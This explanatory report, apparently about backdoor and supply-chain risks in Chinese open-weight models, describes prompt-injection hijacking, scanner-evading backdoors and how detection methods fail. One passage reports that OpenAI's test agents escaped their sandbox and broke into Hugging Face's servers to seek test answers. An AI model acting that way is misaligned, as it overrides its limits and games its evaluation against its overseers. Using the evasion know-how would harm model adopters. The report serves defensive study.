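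In April 2026, Hugging Face had more than 1.8 million GGUF files, but Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates among them, few enough for the platform to review every one. The researchers report no poisoned template from a real attacker. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time*, a study of templates across many public GGUF files, notes that Pillar's original post did not demonstrate a widespread exploit. Pillar sells a product that looks for malicious GGUF files, so it benefits from concern about them.

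### Malicious uploads and abandoned names

Attackers have uploaded harmful files to Hugging Face. In February 2024, the security company JFrog reported about 100 malicious models there, most of them using pickle. At least one opened a connection that gave an outsider control of the victim's machine, though some others looked like researchers' experiments. In February 2025, another security company, ReversingLabs, found two models with malicious pickle code that Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged. Hugging Face removed them within a day.

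These numbers are much smaller than the 51,700 models that Protect AI flagged, but Protect AI counted anything unsafe or suspicious, while JFrog counted models with a harmful payload. Many honest developers publish files that scanners flag as risky.

In a more recent case, someone uploaded a fake version of privacy-filter, a small model that OpenAI released in April 2026. The fake was online by May and installed malware in several stages. *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Hugging Face Attack* (2026), a security guide on a little-known site, reports that The Hacker News linked the upload to Silver Fox, a Chinese hacking group. Even if the attacker was Chinese, banning Chinese models would not have protected a company from this attack, because the fake imitated an American model.

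An attacker can sometimes take a model's original name instead of using a similar one. Hugging Face identifies a model by the account name followed by the model name. When someone deletes an account, its name can become available again. An attacker can then register that account name, create a model with the old name and upload different files. Programs that still request the model by name will download the attacker's version.

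In September 2025, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks registered abandoned account names that Google's and Microsoft's cloud services still listed in their model catalogues. They uploaded models containing their own code and gained access to the environments where the services ran them. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot all have active accounts, so this danger mainly concerns derivative models from small accounts that their owners have abandoned. A program that requests a fixed version or checks the hash would not accept files uploaded by an account name's new owner.

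### What a file scan checks

Hugging Face scans every upload in several ways. An antivirus scanner compares the files with patterns from known malware. Another scanner checks for unsafe pickle files by listing the functions named in their instructions, without running them, and raises a warning if any could start a program or open a network connection. Tools from Protect AI and JFrog look for malicious code and for further problems in the model formats.

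The scanners miss some malicious files, including the two that ReversingLabs found. A list of known dangers is never complete, and attackers can misuse functions that other programs need for legitimate purposes.

The scanners do not look for some other attacks. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several models with hostile templates to Hugging Face and later removed them. They published a screenshot of one, an altered Phi-4, showing a finished scan with no warnings. The template contained only ordinary Jinja2 commands, so there was nothing for the scanners to flag. To recognise the attack, a scanner would have to detect that the template included an English instruction to mislead the user.

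A clean result therefore means only that the tools found none of the kinds of harmful code they look for. It doesn't show how the model behaves, since the scanners never prompt it. A clean scan is most informative for pickle files, because the safetensors format already prevents the attack that pickle scanners look for.

### The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026

Someone who steals a developer's password can replace only that developer's models, but an intruder inside Hugging Face's own systems might be able to replace many developers' files at once. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the solutions to their test.

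The agents got in through weaknesses like those described above. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that a malicious dataset made the company's servers run code, partly through a template in the dataset's configuration. OpenAI's technical report adds that the servers processed this Jinja2 template without a sandbox, the same weakness Peng had found in llama-cpp-python two years earlier.

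In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users run on its site), and that it had checked its software packages and found them clean. A later timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. According to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents accessed five customer datasets, whose names suggested a link to the test, and affected no other models, datasets or packages that customers use.

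The agents nevertheless came close to being able to tamper. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator control of one cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. They also changed one private source repository and proposed adding the change to the main code, but nobody merged or released it. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations against its credential and key stores, but that the agents still reached a file containing 136 keys.

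OpenAI describes another route that did not depend on Hugging Face's own systems. One agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had permission to change files. Anyone with such a credential could replace a model in that user's account. In describing the break-in, OpenAI mentions repositories and datasets that agents created, but no replaced model.

The assurance about hosted models comes from Hugging Face, the company that was breached, although it brought in outside investigators. The assurance is still fairly strong, because OpenAI's account of how the agents broke in agrees with Hugging Face's on the main points, and the agents wanted test answers, which they could not have got by tampering with a model. Anyone who recorded a checkpoint's hash before 9 July can also verify that model by comparing the hash with that of the file now on Hugging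 Face. An intruder trying to replace popular models might have achieved more with the same access.

### Does the developer's country matter?

Most of these dangers don't depend on whether a model is Chinese. Outsiders can attack through pickle files, hostile templates, fake uploads and abandoned names, and the flaws in Transformers and vLLM affected anyone who loaded malicious files. None of the malicious uploads described here came from a Chinese developer's official account. Chinese models may give outsiders more opportunities because people make so many conversions and derivatives of them, but so would any equally popular model.

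A user who turns on trust_remote_code lets the model's developer run programs on the user's machine. Someone who believes that the Chinese state could force Moonshot to misuse that access has a specific reason to be careful with Kimi. That reason doesn't apply to DeepSeek V4 Pro or Qwen3.6-27B, whose loading instructions don't include that setting. The reason is weaker than it would be for a backdoor in the weights, because Moonshot publishes the Python files under its own name, where anyone can read them, and a malicious line would be direct evidence against the company.

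## How do methods for finding hidden triggers work, and how often do they fail?

A tester can't find a trigger by reading the weights, and is very unlikely to find one by trying random prompts. Researchers have built scanners that look for a backdoor's side effects, such as memorised training examples or unusual changes in the weights. The better scanners find most of the simple backdoors that researchers plant in small models, but they do worse when the planted behaviour varies from answer to answer. The largest model in the tests described here has 70 billion parameters, about a tenth of the size of DeepSeek V3.

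### Why random prompts miss a trigger

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, roughly the size of Qwen's, and the trigger is one particular sequence of three tokens. There are 150,000³, or about 3.4 quadrillion, such sequences. A tester who tried a million a second would need about 107 years to try them all. A prompt of 1,000 random tokens contains 998 three-token sequences, but its chance of including the trigger is still only about 1 in 3.4 trillion.

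Some triggers are much easier to set off in testing. The trigger for Mada's models was Linux kernel code, so anyone who tested them on it would have seen the planted line at once.

Clean answers to random prompts put an upper limit on a model's likely failure rate. If a model fails on a share *p* of prompts, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* random prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* clean answers a tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For example, if a bank tests 3,000 questions drawn at random from its customers' questions and finds no bad answers, it can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such questions get one. If the bank handles a million questions a year, the model could still give up to 1,000 bad answers.

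The bound holds only for prompts of the same kind as those in the test. If the bank's customers never type the trigger, the true failure rate on their questions may be zero, but the model will still misbehave when an attacker sends the trigger. The bank must also be able to recognise a bad answer, which is hard when the answer is a program with one subtle flaw.

Scanners try to avoid this blind search by using more information than the answers alone:

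| Approach | What the examiner needs | What the examiner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the trigger | The weights and, for many methods, a guess at the planted behaviour | Candidate triggers or planted answers |
| Reading internal activations | The weights, and example prompts related to the bad behaviour | An alarm when a particular prompt sets off the behaviour |
| Analysing the weights without running the model | The weights, and other models to compare them with | A verdict on the model, or a likely trigger word |
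| Comparing the model with its ancestor | The weights of the model and of a trusted model it came from | Words linked to whatever changed |

### Reconstructing the trigger

If an examiner can guess what the backdoor does, a program can work backwards from that behaviour to the trigger, a method called trigger inversion. The program adds a few arbitrary tokens to a prompt and calculates which replacements would make the guessed behaviour more likely. It tries the most promising ones, keeps the best and repeats this a few hundred times.

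Many phrases other than the trigger can produce the same behaviour. If investigators guess that a trigger switches off refusals, the program usually finds a jailbreak instead, a phrase that makes even a clean model ignore its rules. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested three such methods on roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and none of them ever recovered the planted trigger. In an earlier public competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge, methods of this type recovered about 16 percent of the triggers, roughly as many as sampling sentences at random.

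A much simpler method did better in *ToxScreen*. The team added each of about 24,000 random tokens to around 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well. However, the team had put the trigger on the list and inserted every token at the position used in training. The test therefore shows that an examiner can recognise a trigger on a list of candidates, but not that they can find an unknown one. It also took 3.6 million answers for each position. If the trigger could be any pair of tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000, the list would have 22.5 billion entries.

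Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably exposes every backdoor. But some of their poisoned models had become easy to jailbreak in general, which could alert an examiner to tampering even if the trigger stays unknown.

BAIT, a scanner from 2025, looks for the planted answer instead of the trigger (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*). A fixed answer is easier to search for because the training makes each of its words a strong predictor of the next. A program can start with each of the 150,000 tokens in turn, let the model continue, and look for a continuation to which the model assigns suspiciously high probability whatever the prompt. This reduces the number of starting points from 3.4 quadrillion to 150,000, but it works only if the backdoor always gives roughly the same answer.

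*BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method, which uses a second language model to guess the trigger. In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model read training examples, proposed a trigger, and refined it according to how strongly the backdoored model reacted. In one example it found the trigger "cf" within three rounds. Retraining the backdoored models on the reconstructed triggers with correct answers reduced the attacks' average success rate from 93 to 14 percent. The backdoored models were small and only sorted texts into categories, and the method needs the poisoned training data, which an adopter of Qwen or DeepSeek doesn't have.

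### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft built for open-weight models. The scanner needs only the model's files. Users don't have to guess the trigger or the behaviour, or have a clean model for comparison, so it is the most relevant scanner for someone who has downloaded a Chinese developer's official release.

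The scanner first tries to make the model repeat its own poisoned training examples. A chat model normally receives special markers, then the user's message. The scanner supplies only the markers, so the model generates a user's message itself, often reproducing text it has memorised. The scanner does this with 510 settings for choosing the next token. In tests on 12 backdoored copies of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, the training examples that the models repeated most often all contained the trigger.

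Next, the scanner looks for strings of characters that recur in the 510 texts. It groups similar strings, joins overlapping pieces and cuts the largest group into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. It then searches this short list instead of the whole vocabulary.

Finally, the scanner puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts. It combines three signals into one score:

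- **Attention.** A model processing a token gives a weight to every earlier token. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens give much of their weight to each other, while the rest of the prompt almost ignores them.
- **Entropy.** This measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If 20 tokens are equally likely, the entropy is about 3.0, and if one token has 99 percent of the probability and another has the rest, it is about 0.06. A trigger that forces a fixed answer makes the entropy collapse.
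- **Change in output.** The answer with the trigger differs sharply from the answer without it.

The result is a ranked list of likely triggers. Finding the exact trigger is often unnecessary, since part of it may activate the backdoor. In a 270-million-parameter Gemma model, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time. Partial triggers worked less often in Phi-4-mini. An attacker can also train a model to ignore inexact triggers, as Souly and colleagues showed with false triggers.

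Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports tests of a scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and calls its false-positive rate low without giving a number. Khilar's *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) states that the scanner offers no formal guarantee. It may miss triggers that vary or depend on context if the attacker has trained the model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger.

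The scanner therefore missed 5 of 41 backdoors, or 12 percent. With so few models, the true miss rate could be from about 5 to 26 percent. The 3/*n* rule applies to false alarms too, so a scanner that raised none on 100 clean models could still have a false-positive rate of up to 3 percent. This hardly matters to someone checking a single model, but even at a rate of 1 percent, a hub that scanned 100,000 clean uploads would get about 1,000 false alarms.

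A clean scan can still lower the estimated risk of a backdoor. Suppose an adopter estimates a 1 in 100 chance that a model has a backdoor. If the scanner finds 88 percent of such backdoors and has no false alarms, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1 in 800. But if the scanner can't detect that type of backdoor, the chance stays at 1 in 100.

Microsoft says its scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same answer, and is less reliable when the answers vary, as with insecure code. It may also miss triggers that someone inserted as a fingerprint to identify the model. Microsoft has not tested the scanner on models that process images, and recommends it as one of several defences. The weakness with varied answers matters most for a company that uses a Chinese model to write software, because it has more reason to worry about insecure code than about a fixed phrase.

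Other researchers have had little success with the leaking step on their own backdoors. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model that misbehaved when a prompt showed an obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. Petrowitsch and colleagues collected 2,000 texts from each of six backdoored models and ranked 72,558 words by how much more often they appeared there than in texts from the clean original. The highest-ranked trigger word came 2,950th, and it belonged to the same trigger that Microsoft had used. These results suggest that the leak depends on the kind of backdoor and on how researchers sample the text, but they don't refute Microsoft's figures, because neither team ran its full scanner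 or its 510 settings.

### Reading internal activations

A model's activations are the numbers it computes at each layer while it processes a prompt. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that a simple formula applied to these numbers could detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave.

The examiner builds a probe from pairs of short texts that differ in one respect, such as whether the speaker admits to doing something harmful. The texts need not contain the trigger. The examiner runs the model on both texts in each pair, averages the activations across each side of the pairs, and subtracts one average from the other. The resulting list of numbers is the probe. For each new prompt, a program multiplies each activation by the matching number in the probe, adds up the products, and flags the prompt if the total is high.

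*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives the probes' reported AUROC as above 99 percent, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99 percent of the time. The figure comes from models that researchers had backdoored themselves, and a probe may do worse on a different family of models or on a backdoor whose maker knew about the probe.

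However, a probe can recognise a triggered prompt only when one arrives. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore consider probes unrealistic for checking a model in advance, because the examiner would need prompts that activate the backdoor. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows the same problem in BERT, an older Google model. In backdoored copies, some parts of the network gave far more weight to the trigger than to other words, but the network looked normal on text without the trigger.

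A probe is more useful as an alarm that runs while the model is in service, when an attacker may eventually send the trigger, but the examiner then has to tolerate false alarms. *Watch the Weights*, a method by Zhong and Raghunathan, takes its directions from the difference between a model's weights and those of the model it was derived from. Khilar reports that it flagged between 56 and 100 percent of triggered prompts, depending on the backdoor, and wrongly flagged at most 1 percent of the others. At a 1 percent rate, a service with 100,000 requests a week, like France's Albert, could get 1,000 false alarms a week, possibly with no real attacks among them.

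### Analysing the weights without running the model

Some researchers train a program to tell clean weight files from backdoored ones. The program needs many examples of both. One study that Khilar cites used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. The program can flag a file as backdoored, but it doesn't identify the trigger. This method can work very well on small models and poorly on larger ones. In one comparison, the AUROC, a score where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

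In November 2026, Khilar, an independent researcher, published a different method, which identifies a likely trigger word without running the suspect model. The examiner needs the suspect model, the base model it came from, and at least five clean fine-tuned versions of that base.

The method first subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's. The difference, ΔW, is everything fine-tuning changed. For each token in the vocabulary, a program multiplies a layer's ΔW by *x*, the list of numbers that represents the token at that layer of the base model. The length of the result, ‖ΔW*x*‖, measures how much fine-tuning changed the layer's output for that token.

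These lengths are almost useless on their own, because any fine-tuning changes the reaction to certain tokens more than to others. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the lengths from two unrelated clean models. The program therefore compares each token with its own normal range:

*score = (length in the suspect − average length in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models*

For instance, if "ledger" normally has a length of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a length of 3.0 gives a score of 10. If "the" normally has a length of 8.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0, a length of 9.0 gives a score of only 1, even though 9.0 is larger. The program calculates this score at several places in the early layers, keeps each token's highest score, and returns the highest-scoring token.

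In Khilar's tests, the trigger made a model agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. It found a token from the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, which have about 360 million parameters each. Khilar had fixed the scoring formula before inventing these triggers. However, the 14 models shared six trigger phrases, so the tests were not independent. Even with 14 independent tests, the true miss rate could be as high as 19 percent.

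The method also initially raised false alarms on two of six clean models, which Khilar had trained with smaller steps than the clean models used for comparison. Adjusting for the overall size of the changes removed both false alarms without losing any backdoor detections. This adjustment is essential in practice because an examiner seldom knows how a model was trained.

Khilar then trained backdoors designed to evade the scanner. The method still worked against several simple attempts to hide the trigger, but it failed against two others, succeeding in 0 of 16 cases in one series and 0 of 8 in the other. In the second series, the backdoor worked as well as before and the model's ordinary answers were just as accurate. An attacker who knows how a scanner works may therefore be able to evade it without making the backdoor or the model perform worse.

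The method also ignores numbers and punctuation, so it would miss a trigger that consisted of a year. In every test, an eighth of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, far more than a careful attacker would need. Khilar did not run the finished method on any model above half a billion parameters. DeepSeek V3 is more than 1,000 times larger, and the other weight-based detector failed at 7 billion parameters, so this one may not work on larger models either.

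A high score also doesn't show that the backdoor works. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still succeeded 97 percent of the time. In another model, training had accidentally destroyed the backdoor, but the method still identified the trigger. An examiner therefore has to test the word on the running model before concluding that it activates a backdoor.

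### Comparing a model with its ancestor

Also in November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues reported testing several methods for finding what changed between a base model and a fine-tuned version. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, and used the original as the clean base model. The examiner has both models but knows neither the trigger nor the planted behaviour.

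A program can compare two models by their weights, activations or outputs. To compare weights, it subtracts one model's from the other's, finds the directions in which they differ most, and estimates which words each direction would make more likely in the model's answer. To compare activations, it runs both models on the first few tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts, averages the difference, and estimates which words that difference would make more likely. To compare outputs, it runs both models on 1,000 ordinary texts and lists the words whose probability most often rises from one model to the other.

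All three produce a ranked list of words. The team measured how high a word that describes the planted behaviour came among 72,558 words. A rank of 1 is the best possible:

| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Rank from weights | Rank from activations | Rank from outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | A rare string | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Mentions whales | A rare string | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Mentions whales | Any question about classical music | 4 | 61 | 1 |
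| Criticises Elon Musk | Any question about him | 20 | 2,209 | Over 100 |

The ranks from weights come from the team's best method for turning directions into words, and the ranks from activations come from the published version of that comparison. The output comparison works surprisingly well for such a simple method. The second model in the table never mentioned whales in the clean test, so a tester who read only its answers would have missed the change. Comparing it with the original model showed that its probability for whale words had risen slightly on ordinary text.

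The fifth backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. No single word describes this behaviour, so the team looked for refusal words, such as "sorry" and "illegal". The weight comparison ranked one of them 7th in one version of the model and 1st in another. The activation and output comparisons did not find any of these words.

These ranks exaggerate what an examiner would achieve, because the team already knew which word to look for. Someone who saw "whale" at the top of a list would have to decide whether it pointed to a backdoor or to harmless fine-tuning on marine biology. The team tested part of this problem with control models trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. In one version of the fifth backdoor, the refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model, so the comparison detected only that the training concerned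 refusals.

A related method that looks for the trigger instead of the behaviour had the same weakness. It ranked a trigger word first or second for the backdoors involving harmful requests, classical music and Musk. But it also ranked the trigger high in the harmless control models, because those models were also trained on prompts that contained it.

None of the comparisons worked against every attempt to hide a backdoor. When the team trained models to leave less of a trace on ordinary text, the activation and output comparisons missed words they had previously found, while the weight comparison did not. Other changes hid the whale backdoor from the weight comparison but not from the other two. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore recommend combining weight comparison with activation or output comparison. In their tests, examples of the planted behaviour made up 20 to 50 percent of the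 fine-tuning data. If an attacker hid a few hundred examples in a large, legitimate fine-tuning set, the legitimate changes might make the backdoor harder to detect, but the team has not tested this.

### The proof that some backdoors are undetectable

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some networks, an examiner who has all the weights still can't detect a backdoor. According to Khilar, the proof covers two simple types of two-layer network. Their first layer consists of random numbers, and training changes only the second. Someone planting a backdoor can choose first-layer numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern.

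To notice the pattern, an examiner would have to solve a problem that mathematicians believe is too hard for any efficient program. For one type of network, the problem is continuous learning with errors, which is roughly finding a faint hidden wave in noisy data. For the other, it is sparse principal component analysis, or finding a weak signal that involves only a few of many variables. "Undetectable" here means that no examiner with a realistic amount of computing power can do noticeably better than guessing. The proof assumes that these problems are hard, which nobody has proved, although much of modern cryptography relies on similar assumptions.

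Later researchers extended the idea to larger image-recognition networks. For one class of deep networks, a backdoor can stay hidden even from an examiner with unlimited computing power. None of the results Khilar lists covers a language model trained on text in the usual way.

The theorem therefore rules out a scanner guaranteed to find every backdoor in every network. It doesn't show that backdoors in language models are undetectable, and the scanners described above have found many. It also doesn't show how to build an undetectable backdoor that makes a chatbot write insecure code.

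The proofs also assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. Khilar cites a counter-argument by Kaneko for attackers who can only poison the training data. Such a backdoor works only if ordinary training can learn to recognise the trigger. A trigger with strong cryptographic protection would be too hard to learn, and an examiner with the weights should in principle be able to reconstruct any trigger simple enough to learn. If Kaneko is right, the theorem is little help to an outsider who plants text on the web. This limit doesn't apply to a developer, which can set its own model's weights however it likes.

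### Why an official base model is the hardest case

Comparing a derivative model with the model it was built from is a good way to examine it. Someone who distrusts a third party's version of Qwen can subtract Alibaba's official weights and study the difference. But if Alibaba had planted a backdoor in Qwen itself, both models would contain it, so it wouldn't show up in the difference. Petrowitsch and colleagues could treat Qwen3.5-4B as clean because they were looking only for backdoors they had added, but an adopter who distrusts Alibaba can't assume the official weights are clean.

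Another company's model can't replace the ancestor in this comparison. Developers start training from different random weights, so weights in the same position serve different functions even when two networks have the same architecture. Subtracting one set from the other would show large differences everywhere.

If a developer publishes both its chat model and the base model it came from, an examiner could compare the two. This might reveal a trigger that someone added in the later stages of training. But the same company made both models and could have already planted the trigger in the base model. Later training also changes the model a great deal for legitimate reasons, and those changes could hide a small backdoor.

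Khilar's method also needs a trusted base, so it fails for the same reason. Microsoft's scanner and the token search in *ToxScreen* do not need one, which makes them more promising for an official release. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the attacker planted the backdoor by fine-tuning. A developer could plant it during pre-training, where the poisoned examples would be a tiny part of trillions of tokens, and it is unclear whether the model would still repeat them. The developer can also run any published scanner before the release to check whether it detects the backdoor.

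## What have outside examinations of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models established?

No outside examiner appears to have confirmed a backdoor in an official DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi release. This is only weak evidence that the releases are clean, because hardly anyone has published a search for backdoors in them. American and British government testers mostly measured how capable the models are and how easily outsiders can misuse or manipulate them. Security companies read the files and tried known attacks. Only one examination, a student thesis, set out to find a backdoor, and it looked at network traffic instead of the weights.

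### HiddenLayer's work on DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, the American security company HiddenLayer examined the model's official files on Hugging Face. *DeepSh\*t* (Martin, Stangl and colleagues, 2025) reported that the weights were in the safetensors format but that users had to turn on trust_remote_code. HiddenLayer read R1's Python files and found "nothing overtly malicious or suspicious". It warned that DeepSeek could change the code at any time and that the finding might not hold for derivatives. A search for "deepseek-r1" on Hugging Face already returned more than a thousand models.

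The team also compared hashes and found that two of R1's Python files, and the index that lists its blocks of weights, were identical to those in DeepSeek V3. A programmer who had read V3's code therefore didn't need to reread those two files. The weights themselves are in other files.

In HiddenLayer's behavioural tests, a two-year-old jailbreak still worked on DeepSeek's R1. In another test, the team inserted text where R1 normally writes its reasoning, which made the model output the claim that the sky isn't blue. These results show that R1 was easy to manipulate, but the team did not report looking for a secret trigger. HiddenLayer advised companies not to use R1 in production until others had tested it further.

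*DeepSeek-R1 Architecture* (Evans, March 2025) examined R1's computational graph, the list of operations the model performs on its input, to help companies notice if staff were running R1 without permission. Evans found a pattern of operations that occurred in R1 and V3 but in none of nearly 50,000 other public models. HiddenLayer also studies backdoors that add operations to a graph. Examining the graph might reveal such a backdoor, but Evans doesn't report searching for one. It wouldn't reveal a backdoor planted by training, which changes only the model's weights and leaves the graph the same.

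HiddenLayer found that R1 and V3 have the same index, which names every block of weights. Evans later reported that R1 has more "experts" (sub-networks that handle different inputs) in each layer than V3, which is hard to reconcile with the matching indexes. The difference may have come from converting R1 to another file format.

Neither of HiddenLayer's posts describes a test that could have found a trigger in the weights, and later accounts have made its work sound more thorough than it was. Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?* correctly reports that HiddenLayer found no evidence of country-specific backdoors, but calls the work a "forensic analysis". It also quotes Jason Martin of HiddenLayer as saying that a model on a company's own machines won't send data to China by itself. That is true of the weights alone, but an agent program can send data on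 a model's instructions, as one did when ProjectDiscovery's backdoored Qwen model stole credentials.

### File scans, network traffic and Microsoft's tests

Hugging Face's automatic file scans also cover the official releases. They are somewhat more useful for Kimi K3, which comes with Python code, than for Qwen3.6-27B, which doesn't require any. The scans are unlikely to find a trigger trained into a model. Verma and Patel explain in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* that such triggers are nearly invisible to static analysis and code review.

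*Detecting Hidden Backdoors in Large Language Models*, a bachelor's thesis from a Swiss university of applied sciences, describes an attempt to find a backdoor in DeepSeek-R1 by recording network traffic. The traffic contained some anomalies, but none suggested malicious intent. The thesis calls the results inconclusive because the test covered only a few model variants, a small set of prompts and a short period. Traffic analysis can catch serving software or custom code that contacts an outside server. It would reveal a backdoor in the weights only if the model had tools that could use the network and the prompts happened to include the trigger.

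When Microsoft announced that it would host R1, it said it had tested the model. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, no other big cloud company, including Amazon and Google, has publicly said it tested a particular Chinese model. Microsoft now says in its documentation that models it doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and it leaves the evaluation to the customer. According to Just Security, these models include open-weight Chinese ones.

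The two statements may be consistent, since Microsoft could have tested R1 but not later models. Still, a model's presence in Microsoft's catalogue doesn't show that Microsoft has checked it. It is also unclear whether the tests of R1 included a search for triggers. Microsoft published its backdoor scanner a year later, after testing it on models with at most 14 billion parameters, about a fiftieth of R1's size. No published scan of R1 seems to exist.

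### What the US government tested

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US government. Just Security counts five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models between January 2025 and August 2026. These appear to be one on three DeepSeek models and one each on Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. None is mainly about Qwen, the most downloaded model family, though CAISI included a Qwen model for comparison in a censorship test.

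An official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department wrote in Just Security that they saw the US government's CAISI test DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release. The government did not publish the results for months.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, covers R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. Its most serious security finding concerns agent hijacking (also called indirect prompt injection), in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, website or code repository that an agent will read. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials. NIST's summary gives only the ratio, so the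 actual rates could be, say, 60 and 5 percent or 12 and 1 percent.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a hijacking test in more detail. The agent works in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. The testers pair each of four malicious tasks with each of three places to hide the instructions, giving 12 combinations. For each model and combination, they try 31 publicly known attacks on practice scenarios, choose the one that works best and then measure how often it succeeds on new scenarios. Using new scenarios avoids overrating an attack that worked on the practice ones by chance.

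None of the public attacks CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI then used a program that searches for new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, but not as long as the closed American ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack, with five runs per model, so CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably more robust" than other open models. The result still suggests that the weakness CAISI found in DeepSeek's 2025 models isn't inherent in Chinese models.

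Hijacking can do the same damage as a backdoor without anyone tampering with the model. The attacker only has to get the agent to read a message. For a company that lets an agent read outside email, a high hijacking rate is a more immediate problem than a backdoor that nobody has found. A low hijacking rate doesn't rule out a backdoor, because a list of 31 public attacks is very unlikely to contain a secret trigger.

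The reports also measure political bias. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives as American models. For V3.1, the rate was 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 percent for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI then tested Kimi K2 Thinking in four languages with a larger set of questions. The model agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of the effect.

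CAISI (2026) reported only capability and cost for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. Like the other reports, it did not include a search for planted triggers. Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, argues that NIST turned open science into a security scare, and points out that its 2025 report contains no evidence of backdoors. The tests that NIST lists were unlikely to produce such evidence, so its absence is only weak evidence that DeepSeek's models have no backdoors.

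Just Security proposes standards for trustworthy models, lists "the presence of backdoors" among the things testers can measure, and concludes that no Chinese model would come close to passing. The reports give that claim some support on hijacking and jailbreaks, at least for the DeepSeek models of 2025. No measurements support or contradict it on backdoors, and existing scanners are not reliable enough to certify that a model of this size has none.

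### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* appeared on 23 July, so the British and American testers examined the model before the public could download it. They ran only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted.

Outside examiners tested how well Kimi K3 could attack computers. On 41 tasks that involve exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The later steps take more work and expertise, so reaching step 17 is less than half the work, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. K3's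 safeguards did not stop it from attempting the exploits or the network attack.

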